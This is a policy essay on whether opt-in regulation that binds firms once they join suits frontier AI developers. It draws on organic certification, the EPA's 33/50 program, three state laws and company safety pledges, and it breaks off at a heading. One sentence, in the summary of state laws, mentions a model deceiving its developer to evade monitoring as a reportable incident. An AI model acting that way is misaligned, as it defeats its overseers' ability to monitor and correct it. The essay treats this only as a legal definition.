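# Opt-In Regulation That Becomes Binding on Entry, and Whether It Suits Frontier AI

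## How voluntary entry can create a binding duty

An opt-in binding regime is a regulatory scheme that firms may choose to join, but whose duties are legally enforceable against those that do. Examples include organic certification, some eco-labels, and the programs under which American companies may receive personal data from Europe. Since 2025, legislators and policy writers have tried to adapt the design to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

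Opt-in regulation that becomes binding on entry falls between a pledge and a mandate. A pledge is a public promise with no legal consequence designed into it, and the firm that made it can drop it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a safety guarantee for new releases when, as Thomas (2026) recounts in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, it no longer saw the sense in "unilateral commitments" while its competitors pressed on. A pledge can still have unintended legal effects. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts may treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what reasonable care looks like, so a plaintiff may later cite a company's published safety promise against it, though the weight of that evidence depends on the court.

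A mandate covers every firm of a given kind, whether or not the firm agreed. It can be hard to distinguish from an opt-in regime because it can also have "members." Thomas's preferred model is FINRA, the industry-run body that regulates American brokers under government supervision, and a brokerage firm must belong to it to trade securities. Choosing to become a broker doesn't make that membership opt-in, any more than choosing to drive makes a driver's license optional. A better test is whether a firm can decline to join and carry on the same business. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains ideas of both kinds. If a government made the newest AI chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme, a company that refused would still have older chips and perhaps a business. The paper also envisages a rule that only developers under oversight could lawfully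 train risky models, which would be a licensing requirement.

### The five elements

Consider a farm. It may ignore the American organic rules for as long as it likes. Once it sells its tomatoes under the word "organic", the rules apply to those tomatoes: under the U.S. Code's *National organic production program*, a person may use the word only for products grown and handled to the statute's standards. (Farms with no more than $5,000 a year in sales are exempt.)

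Voluntary entry can create a binding duty through five elements: a choice to enter, an inducement (what the firm gains by joining), an act that triggers the duty, an enforcer, and terms of exit. Ball (2025) proposes a scheme with most of these elements in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Its inducement is a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for a firm that meets stated conditions. The safe harbor would shield developers from tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed) when the harm came from someone else's misuse of a model.

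| Element | Organic farm | Ball's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice to enter | A farmer can grow and sell food without ever applying | A developer can stay under ordinary tort law |
| Inducement | Use of the word "organic" and the government seal | Safe harbor from tort claims over misuse by others |
| Triggering act | Selling or labeling a product as organic | Opting in to certification by a licensed private body |
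| Enforcer | A certifier that inspects every year, with state and federal officials behind it | A private body that audits every year, with a government commission behind it |
| Terms of exit | Give up the certificate and the word | Loss of the safe harbor for non-compliance; no terms for a developer that simply wants to leave |

Farms can choose whether to join the organic scheme, but the scheme depends on a mandatory rule that nobody outside it may use the word "organic." Without that ban, any farm could print the label, and the certificate would be worth very little. An opt-in regime needs some background law that makes joining more attractive than staying out. In Ball's design, that is tort law. A safe harbor's value depends on the lawsuits it prevents, so if courts were unwilling to hold developers responsible for their customers' misuse, developers would have almost no reason to join.

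The private body that enforces Ball's proposal also has limited power. It can withdraw the safe harbor, and a developer that behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence loses it in any case. But the proposal's outline doesn't let the body fine members or order them to do anything. The sanction is losing the safe harbor, along with some embarrassment, which Ball thinks may matter more to these companies than an ordinary fine. A developer that no longer values the safe harbor has little to fear. This puts the proposal near the edge of the definition, because its duties are conditions for keeping a privilege, and whether they count as "enforceable" depends on how much members want it.

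California's SB 813, a state bill on independent assessment of AI systems, initially offered developers a large inducement to enter. In April 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the bill as granting civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a designated private body had certified. One version of the bill's official digest, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, describes a milder benefit, a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The governor signed the bill in September 2026. The digest of the final text lists tasks for a state agency and for the organizations that will do the assessing, but it lists no benefit for developers and no duty, even for those that enter. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls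 the result a voluntary framework, which is fair because entry is optional.

Whether to offer legal protection at all is contested. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), opposes any immunity, safe harbor or presumption in return for compliance with a federal regime.

### How voluntary schemes go wrong

Economists have named the usual failures, and most of them have occurred in the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share prices of other chemical companies fell as well as Union Carbide's. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a voluntary code of environmental and safety practice. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) drew on several studies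 of what followed.

*Free riding* is getting a benefit that others pay for. A chemical company that stayed out of Responsible Care still gained if the code improved the whole industry's reputation.

*Adverse selection* is the tendency of a scheme to attract the firms that least deserve its benefits. Dirtier firms were generally more likely to join Responsible Care, which for its first decade let members monitor themselves and had no record of expelling anyone.

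*Moral hazard* means taking less care once protected from the consequences. Lenox reports no sign that members cut toxic emissions faster than outsiders, and weak evidence that they cut them more slowly.

*Additionality* is the improvement a scheme causes beyond what its members would have done anyway. If a company already tests its models for dangerous capabilities and joins a scheme that requires the same tests, the additionality is zero.

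Additionality is the hardest of the four to see, because raw totals nearly always make the scheme look more effective than it was. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 program, which asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 1995. Prakash, in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, finds the results encouraging. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell 15.4 percent from 1988 to 1990 and another 46.9 percent from 1990 to 1995, a total drop of about 55 percent. But the first drop came before the program began. Releases of other chemicals that companies had to report, but that the program did not target, also fell 25.3 percent between 1990 and 1995. If the 17 had fallen at that same rate after 1990, their total decline since 1988 would have been about 37 percent. The program therefore accounts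 for at most about 18 of the 55 percentage points, if the other chemicals are a fair comparison. They may not be, since the EPA chose the 17 partly because companies could reduce them with known techniques, and only 13 percent of the facilities it approached signed up. Prakash recommends comparing joiners with non-joiners and with their own earlier performance, but these totals show neither comparison.

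Fixing one of these failures can also worsen another. The standard remedy for free riding is to limit the benefit to members, and Prakash suggests a logo or certificate that shows outsiders who has joined. But a members-only benefit also attracts firms that join mainly to shield themselves. Protection from lawsuits, for example, is worth most to the developers most likely to be sued. A scheme that increases the benefit without screening applicants may end up with mostly these firms as members.

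### Two meanings of "binding" and two of "ratchet"

"Binding" can mean that members must comply while they belong, or that they cannot easily leave. Organic certification is binding in the first sense but hardly in the second. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Granting certification*, a certificate lasts until the farm surrenders it or an official or certifier suspends or revokes it. The *Surrender of Certification Form* from CCOF, an organic certifier, requires a departing farm to comply fully, including with inspections and fees, until its departure date, which cannot be in the past. After that date, the farm gives up all organic claims. The Maryland Department of Agriculture's *Voluntary Surrender of Organic Certification* estimates the cost of leaving at $0.

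A farm that leaves organic certification and sprays prohibited substances cannot return quickly, because its land must go three years without them before its harvest can carry the organic label. This wait deters casual exit without penalizing or restricting it.

For tomatoes, easy exit does little harm because the farm loses the label and shoppers can see that it has. Easy exit matters more when the scheme exists to prevent a disaster. Lenox observes that a firm can escape punishment under a voluntary program simply by quitting, and a developer might most want to quit when a duty would delay an important release. One remedy is a trailing duty, which continues after a member leaves. For example, a developer might have to keep monitoring a model it released while certified. That would make a scheme more binding in the second sense, but presumably less inviting to join.

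"Ratchet" also has a broader and a narrower sense. In the narrower sense, it is a rule or process that lets the duties of existing members tighten but not easily loosen. A timetable for revising duties is not a ratchet unless something also makes them easier to tighten than to loosen. The version of SB 813 before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2026 would have required a state commission to review its standards at least once a year and revise them as appropriate (*SB 813*, 2026). That wording does not favor stricter standards over laxer ones.

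In the wider sense, a ratchet turns a voluntary standard into law for everyone, including firms that never joined. This has already happened in frontier AI. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to model capabilities. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how, for some time afterwards, developers wrote and enforced their own frameworks of this kind. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor approved that September, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

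A company deciding whether to join will care which ratchet it faces. Under the narrow kind, it takes on future costs that its rivals can avoid by staying out. The wide kind eventually applies to rivals too, and Prakash notes that technically advanced firms may welcome this, since stricter law raises the cost of competing with them. Other firms join in the hope of preventing regulation, which Lenox lists among the main motives for industry codes. They would see the wide ratchet as defeating their purpose in joining.

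### When the members would be a handful of firms

Estimates of the number of frontier developers vary. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five, while Thomas imagines an American self-regulatory body with perhaps a dozen members. Any list would include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ARI (2026) names among the leading developers that have published their own blueprints for federal legislation. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a forum post, adds xAI and, among Chinese companies, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Legislators need measurable criteria rather than a list of names. Illinois's SB 315 applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills often set a high threshold for training.

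A small group of companies can be easier to oversee. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerages, and Thomas says a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide among them, whereas a dozen AI companies would get much closer attention. Ball thinks the government can oversee a few firms without first building a large bureaucracy, and expects smaller companies to copy the leaders' practices. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with about five developers, the government might do better to assess them itself than to create a market of private assessors.

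Refusals would matter more in frontier AI than they did in the 33/50 program. That program could run with 13 percent of the facilities it approached because that was 1,300 facilities, and each one that cut its emissions did some good regardless of the rest, whereas 13 percent of five developers is less than one company. If four join and the fifth does not, the fifth can release sooner, which puts the four under the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its guarantee. Thomas concludes from this that no voluntary scheme can stop the competition that erodes safety spending, and that membership has to be compulsory. An opt-in scheme could instead include a minimum-participation clause, under which duties begin only when a stated number of firms have joined. This spares early joiners from carrying costs alone, but gives any firm needed to reach that number considerable leverage over the terms.

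Peer pressure may not work with so few companies either. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would let the government revoke a certifier's license, which would strip the safe harbor from every company it had certified. Each company would then have a reason to avoid certifiers with careless members. Thomas objects that this pressure weakens when a certifier has few members. If five developers were spread across several competing certifiers, some certifiers would have only one or two members and would also find it expensive to fail any of them.

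Having so few companies also makes a voluntary program harder to evaluate. When thousands of farms or factories are eligible, researchers can compare those that joined with similar ones that did not, and estimate additionality, which is the change the program caused beyond what would have happened anyway. Five companies that are all different and changing quickly do not provide an adequate comparison group.

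Organic farming can succeed even if most farms ignore it, but a scheme meant to prevent catastrophes from the most capable AI needs the companies building that AI to take part. An opt-in binding regime would therefore suit frontier AI only if it could draw those few companies into stronger safety duties than they would otherwise have, and hold them to those duties once compliance became expensive.

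## What frontier developers already owe and what they have only promised

Whether an opt-in regime adds anything depends on what its members would already have to do without it. In the United States, most of the law written specifically for frontier developers comes from three states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois delays its heaviest duties by another year.

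### Three state laws

The laws resemble each other because New York amended its act to match California's, and Illinois then borrowed from both. All three define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they count later fine-tuning toward that total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York act does not cover a company that only builds products on someone else's model.

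The central duty, which falls on large developers, is to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company decides when a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). But the text the California Legislature passed lets the company choose the thresholds and safeguards. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter because it requires the framework to cover these things "in detail." Neither law sets a maximum level of risk for a model.

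The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises more faces a greater risk of fines. This gives developers an incentive to promise less.

All frontier developers, large or not, must also report "critical safety incidents," a narrow term. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt as a result, none of the three laws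 would require the company to report the theft.

The laws differ mostly in their deadlines and fines. Illinois also requires an audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes in detail.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
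| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

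The fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that qualifies as large, though a state could pursue several violations at once. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines. The clauses that set them in California and New York cover only large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents, but it would face no fine under those clauses for failing to report them.

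New York and Illinois impose a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for violating their registration rules. New York's act also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, which California's agency lacks. That power could matter more than the fines, since the department can add details without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois's audit requirement is the first of its kind in the country. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit checks compliance with the act's framework requirements, so a company with an undemanding framework could presumably pass.

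Models that a developer uses only in-house get less scrutiny. A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outside testers access for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* exempts access for research too. For internal use, large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months.

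### An opt-in clause inside the state laws

Each of the three laws also contains a small opt-in regime that binds those who enter it. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. Once it does, meeting that standard satisfies California's requirement, and failing to meet it violates California law. The developer can revoke its declaration, which restores the ordinary state duty.

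A guidance document doesn't normally bind anyone, but a developer that filed the declaration would make the document enforceable against itself. In return, it could work to one reporting standard where it might otherwise have two. Easy exit does no harm here, because a company that leaves becomes subject to a state duty of similar strictness. A new safety scheme would lack that protection if no mandatory rule applied to companies that left it.

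New York's clause works much the same way, except that developers must also send the state copies of their federal reports. The Illinois clause goes further, covering independent audits and the mitigation of catastrophic risks as well as incident reports. Morrison Foerster notes that a federal regime qualifies only if it requires such audits. If a federal agency wrote a demanding voluntary standard with audits, Illinois might therefore give developers a reason to adopt it and then enforce it, without an act of Congress. Illinois would first have to accept the standard as equivalent to its own.

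### Federal and European law

Congress has passed no counterpart to these laws. As of December 4, 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

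The Trump administration has meanwhile tried to limit state regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The gap an opt-in regime would fill could therefore shrink or grow considerably within a few years. If the MONITOR Act passed, a voluntary scheme for testing before release would add little. If the state laws no longer applied, even a scheme that required only frameworks and incident reports would be an improvement.

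According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), parts of the European Union's AI Act impose comparable duties to assess and disclose risks, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

### What companies have promised

In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included red-teaming their own models (attacking them to find flaws), sharing information about risks, guarding unreleased model weights and rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation on the same issues came into force.

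Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version of the promises applied only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. A signatory that was behind its rivals could have released its best model yet without the promises applying. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

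At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the White House list. The newcomers included xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. The Seoul commitments center on safety frameworks of the kind that SB 53 later required. Signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance, which is probably the most demanding promise in any of these documents.

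OpenAI and Anthropic went further and signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute that gave it direct access to their models for risk assessments. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a 2026 executive order supports its testing agreements. These agreements are closer to outside checking than public promises are, but developers still choose whether to sign them.

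On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls." The plan has no enforcer, so "morally binding" is an accurate label. Its promise of audits also overlaps with Illinois law, which will require them of large developers from 2028.

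Companies may not have committed to the newest set of AI principles, the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published them on December 4, 2026, and they grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from those companies only as participants who contributed, and says the principles do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system."

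It has been easy to recruit companies for pledges and discussions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined the White House, Seoul and Joint Commitment pledges and took part in the Dumfries House discussions. Their participation is weak evidence that they would join a scheme with enforceable duties.

### Whether companies kept their promises

The most thorough check, by Wang and colleagues, covers the 2023 White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator is whether a company includes AI systems in its existing bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by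 discussion.

The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, while Apple came last at 13. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023.

Wang and colleagues suspect that difference arose because the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, not because signing early made companies behave better. They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for everyone else. But this is nearly the same finding, since the forum's six members were the seven original signatories minus Inflection.

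A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of what they did. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the paper gives averages of both 17 and 23 percent, depending on whether Palantir gets no points or full marks. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their defenses, because those details could help thieves.

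Silence about bug bounties is harder to excuse, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it. Companies averaged 34 percent on the commitment to encourage outside reporting, and eight scored zero. These scores are probably the study's best evidence that some signatories did not keep their promises. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty program without saying that the program covered its AI systems, and no one was responsible for telling the company whether that was enough.

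Some of the high scores are generous too. Companies that made no audio or image models received all four watermarking points. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

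An earlier review by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä in *MIT Technology Review* reached similar results with a different method. Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found more progress on technical measures, such as red-teaming and watermarking, than on sharing information and reporting to the public.

Neither review can show that signing led companies to do anything they would not have done anyway. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the companies signed and no comparison group of companies that never signed. They recommend that future signatories publish a report about six months after signing, partly to show what they changed because of the pledge.

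### What pledges are good for

Defenders of pledges argue that they let companies find out what is practical before legislatures require it. Wang and colleagues, who are mostly critical, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and use the same practices in several countries. Safety frameworks are the best example. They began as voluntary documents, and SB 53's findings describe them as an industry best practice. Legislators could require them with some confidence that companies could produce them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the latest pledge as in many ways a positive step, though it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI.

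Critics can cite the same finding in SB 53, which also states that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and that mandatory reporting was therefore necessary. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same words. Wang and colleagues add that a pledge can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission also called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

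The defenders explain how to draft a duty much better than how to hold a company to it once compliance becomes expensive. They would need to explain cases like Anthropic's dropped safety guarantee. The history of frameworks doesn't help their case much. California stepped in because voluntary reporting had been uneven, even among companies with strong reasons to look responsible.

The easiest version of an opt-in regime, which would require only a published framework and incident reports, would add almost nothing for large American developers because they already owe both in California. Duties that companies have promised but no law enforces are better candidates for the regime, because the companies have accepted them in principle and would find it awkward to call them unreasonable. Duties that nobody has accepted would add more, but companies would need a larger inducement to opt in. The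 table sorts the main duties by their status under the three state laws and the pledges.

| Duty | Status | Where it stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | In law | California now, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028; the company chooses the contents |
| Report critical safety incidents | In law | California now, New York and Illinois from 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | In law | Large developers only, normally every three months |
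| Hire an independent auditor | In law in Illinois from 2028; otherwise promised only | The Joint Commitment also includes audits |
| Give a federal body access to models for testing | Promised only | Agreements with CAISI or its predecessor |
| Share information about risks with other companies | Promised only | White House commitments |
| Reward outsiders who find weaknesses | Promised only | White House commitments |
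| Hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds | Promised only, unless the company's own framework requires it | Seoul commitments |
| Meet a minimum safety level that someone other than the developer sets | Neither | No state law or pledge sets one |
| Get government approval before release | Neither | The MONITOR Act would require it |
| Report a theft of model weights that has harmed no one | Neither | Outside the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident |

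## Choosing what developers receive for joining

The safety duties that would add most are the ones that no developer has yet accepted, and companies will want something in return for them. A company has reason to join an opt-in regime when:

*inducement + cost of staying out > cost of the added duties*

The inducement is the value to the company of whatever only members receive. The loss from staying out includes only what joining would remove, such as more frequent inspections, so a danger that members and outsiders face equally doesn't count. The burden of the added duties includes only what the scheme requires beyond what the company already does, whether by law or by habit. Part of that burden is delay, which may matter more to a frontier developer than the auditors' fees.

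The easiest companies to recruit are those that would have to change least. Suppose a scheme requires safety testing that costs $50 million a year (all these figures are invented). Developer A already spends $45 million on such tests, and Developer B spends $10 million. An inducement worth $15 million a year would attract A, which would have to spend only $5 million more, but not B, which would have to spend another $40 million. An inducement worth $41 million would attract both, but A would then receive $41 million for $5 million of extra testing.

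Inducements also differ in who pays for them, and the people who pay may have no say in the bargain.

| Inducement | Who pays | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market premium | Customers, through higher prices or a preference for members | Customers don't notice the label or don't value it |
| Lighter inspection | The public, if inspectors miss violations | Members exploit the gap; the offer is worth little where inspections are already rare |
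| Avoiding a threatened mandate | The public, if the mandate would have been stricter | Companies don't believe the threat, or wait for others to head it off |
| Protection from lawsuits | People whom the product injures | Members take less care, victims go without compensation, and the riskiest firms have most reason to join |

### Publicity and lighter inspection in the 33/50 program

A government can offer a market premium at little expense. Ball expects official certification to help developers sell AI to large companies, especially in regulated industries. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of SB 813, likewise suggests that the trust of businesses, consumers and government purchasers could be enough reward for getting certified.

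The 33/50 program, which targeted 17 toxic chemicals, also relied on publicity. The EPA offered members public recognition and some technical help. It said it offered nothing more and that members would get "no relief from normal enforcement attention."

Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested whether that was true. They followed 319 manufacturing companies with 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. About half of the companies had joined. Innes and Sam estimated what led a company to join, and then how joining affected its toxicity-weighted releases of the 17 chemicals, its inspections under the Clean Air Act and the enforcement actions against it. Because companies that join may differ from others in ways the data don't show, Innes and Sam also tested for such differences and corrected for them in the pollution estimate.

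Companies with more to fear from inspectors were more likely to join. An enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 raised a company's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. Members then got gentler treatment, despite what the EPA had said. By 1995, membership had reduced inspections by 26 or 37 percent, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 percent. The raw figures for inspections show a smaller difference in the same direction. In an average year, inspectors visited 32 percent of members' facilities before the program and 30 percent once it was running. The share rose from 25 to 28 percent for other companies.

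The official inducement seems to have had much less effect. Innes and Sam found no sign that companies joined to win environmentally minded customers. This isn't surprising, since even researchers had to put in effort to identify the members.

The program may nevertheless have reduced pollution. Members in this sample had cut their releases by only 18.5 percent before the program started, against 35.5 percent for other companies, which counts against critics' suspicion that companies joined because they had already nearly met the targets. Innes and Sam estimate that joining then reduced members' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level. But Khanna and Damon had put the effect below 19 percent, and Vidovic and Khanna had argued that it disappeared once they accounted for changes over time.

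The 45 percent figure is probably on the high side. Members produced about 59 percent of all releases of the 17 chemicals in 1990, so if every member had cut that much, the program would have reduced the national total by about 26 percent. The cruder comparison with chemicals that the program didn't target implies a reduction of at most about 22 percent (or 18 percentage points, measured from 1988), although it doesn't weight releases by toxicity. It is also odd that between 70 and 85 percent of the estimated effect came in 1992, the first year after these companies joined. Drawing up the required plan may have revealed some cheap cuts, or some companies may have joined with a large cut already scheduled, which a statistical correction can't entirely rule out.

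The program is better evidence about inducements than about binding duties, because nobody could enforce its targets. It suggests that companies will volunteer in exchange for less scrutiny, even when the regulator won't admit to offering it. But a government can only relax scrutiny that already exists, and frontier developers face very little. The state laws rely mainly on companies' own reports, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028.

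Relief from paperwork might be worth more. The EPA's later Performance Track program openly offered its members less frequent reporting and faster permit reviews. A frontier developer that will soon have to report to three states might value similar relief, though probably not enough to accept a duty that could delay a release.

### Joining to head off a mandate

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes a trade association official for the home appliance industry, who said that the only way to avoid government regulation was to "move faster than the government." Economists have turned this idea into a theory of why firms volunteer. In the model in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), the threat of legislation induces polluters to enter an agreement. Both sides may prefer an agreement because it can give companies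 more flexibility and cost less to administer.

Say a mandate would cost a company $100 million a year and has a 30 percent chance of passing. The company would accept voluntary duties costing up to $30 million a year if doing so removed the threat of the mandate. Those duties would be weaker than the mandate, but the public would get them for certain. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how safety improves with spending. If the cheapest measures provide most of the benefit, $30 million might buy well over 30 percent of it. But it might buy almost nothing if a safeguard is nearly useless until it is complete, as may be true of defenses against a foreign intelligence service. A company that negotiates well could also end up with duties that cost less, since $30 million is the most it would accept.

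Maxwell and colleagues also include the public in their model. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to organize and lobby for stricter rules. Companies can prevent a mandate by cutting just enough that lobbying is no longer worthwhile. They don't do this if consumers find it very hard to organize. If consumers can organize very easily, the cuts needed to prevent lobbying may cost too much, so companies may make none voluntarily and fight the mandate instead.

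The voluntary result can therefore be weaker than the mandate it displaces without leaving consumers worse off, because they avoid the cost of lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues show this under certain conditions, including that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. They acknowledge that the level of protection may be even further from the ideal than under the mandate. The argument also assumes that the people who would be harmed are the ones deciding whether to lobby, but a catastrophe from frontier AI could harm people in countries with no influence over American law.

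Maxwell and colleagues also tested the theory on American states between 1987 and 1992, when releases of 17 then-unregulated chemicals fell by 40 percent. Releases were lower, relative to industrial output, in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. Innes and Sam later found that companies that joined 33/50 were more likely to operate in states with more Sierra Club members. Both findings fit the theory, but membership in conservation groups is a rough measure of what companies expected from legislators.

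In their model, Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary measures are binding, for example because a company has built them into its factories. This assumption is a reason to prefer an opt-in binding regime to a safety pledge, which isn't binding in that way. If a developer can drop its pledge once legislators have turned to other issues, the public gives up the mandate and may get nothing in return.

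Other work in this tradition is less encouraging. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, point out that a threat against a whole industry creates a free-rider problem, since each firm would like the others to do the work of removing it. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argue that governments may turn to voluntary programs because political opposition has ruled out anything stronger. In that case there is no threat, and the program offers only modest help and good publicity. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* finds that a firm's early voluntary improvements benefit society if the regulator can only respond with a mandate, but harm it if the regulator opts for a negotiated agreement. That is a reason for caution about building an opt-in scheme around the safety frameworks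 that developers have already written.

The threat of mandatory regulation facing frontier developers is hard to gauge. Congress is considering bills but has passed none, and the Trump administration opposes much of what the states have done. Some companies also say they want a mandate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory outside testing and government power to block models that fail. A company that sincerely wants such a law, perhaps because it would bind rivals too, gains nothing by joining an opt-in scheme to prevent it.

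### Ball's plan for protection from lawsuits

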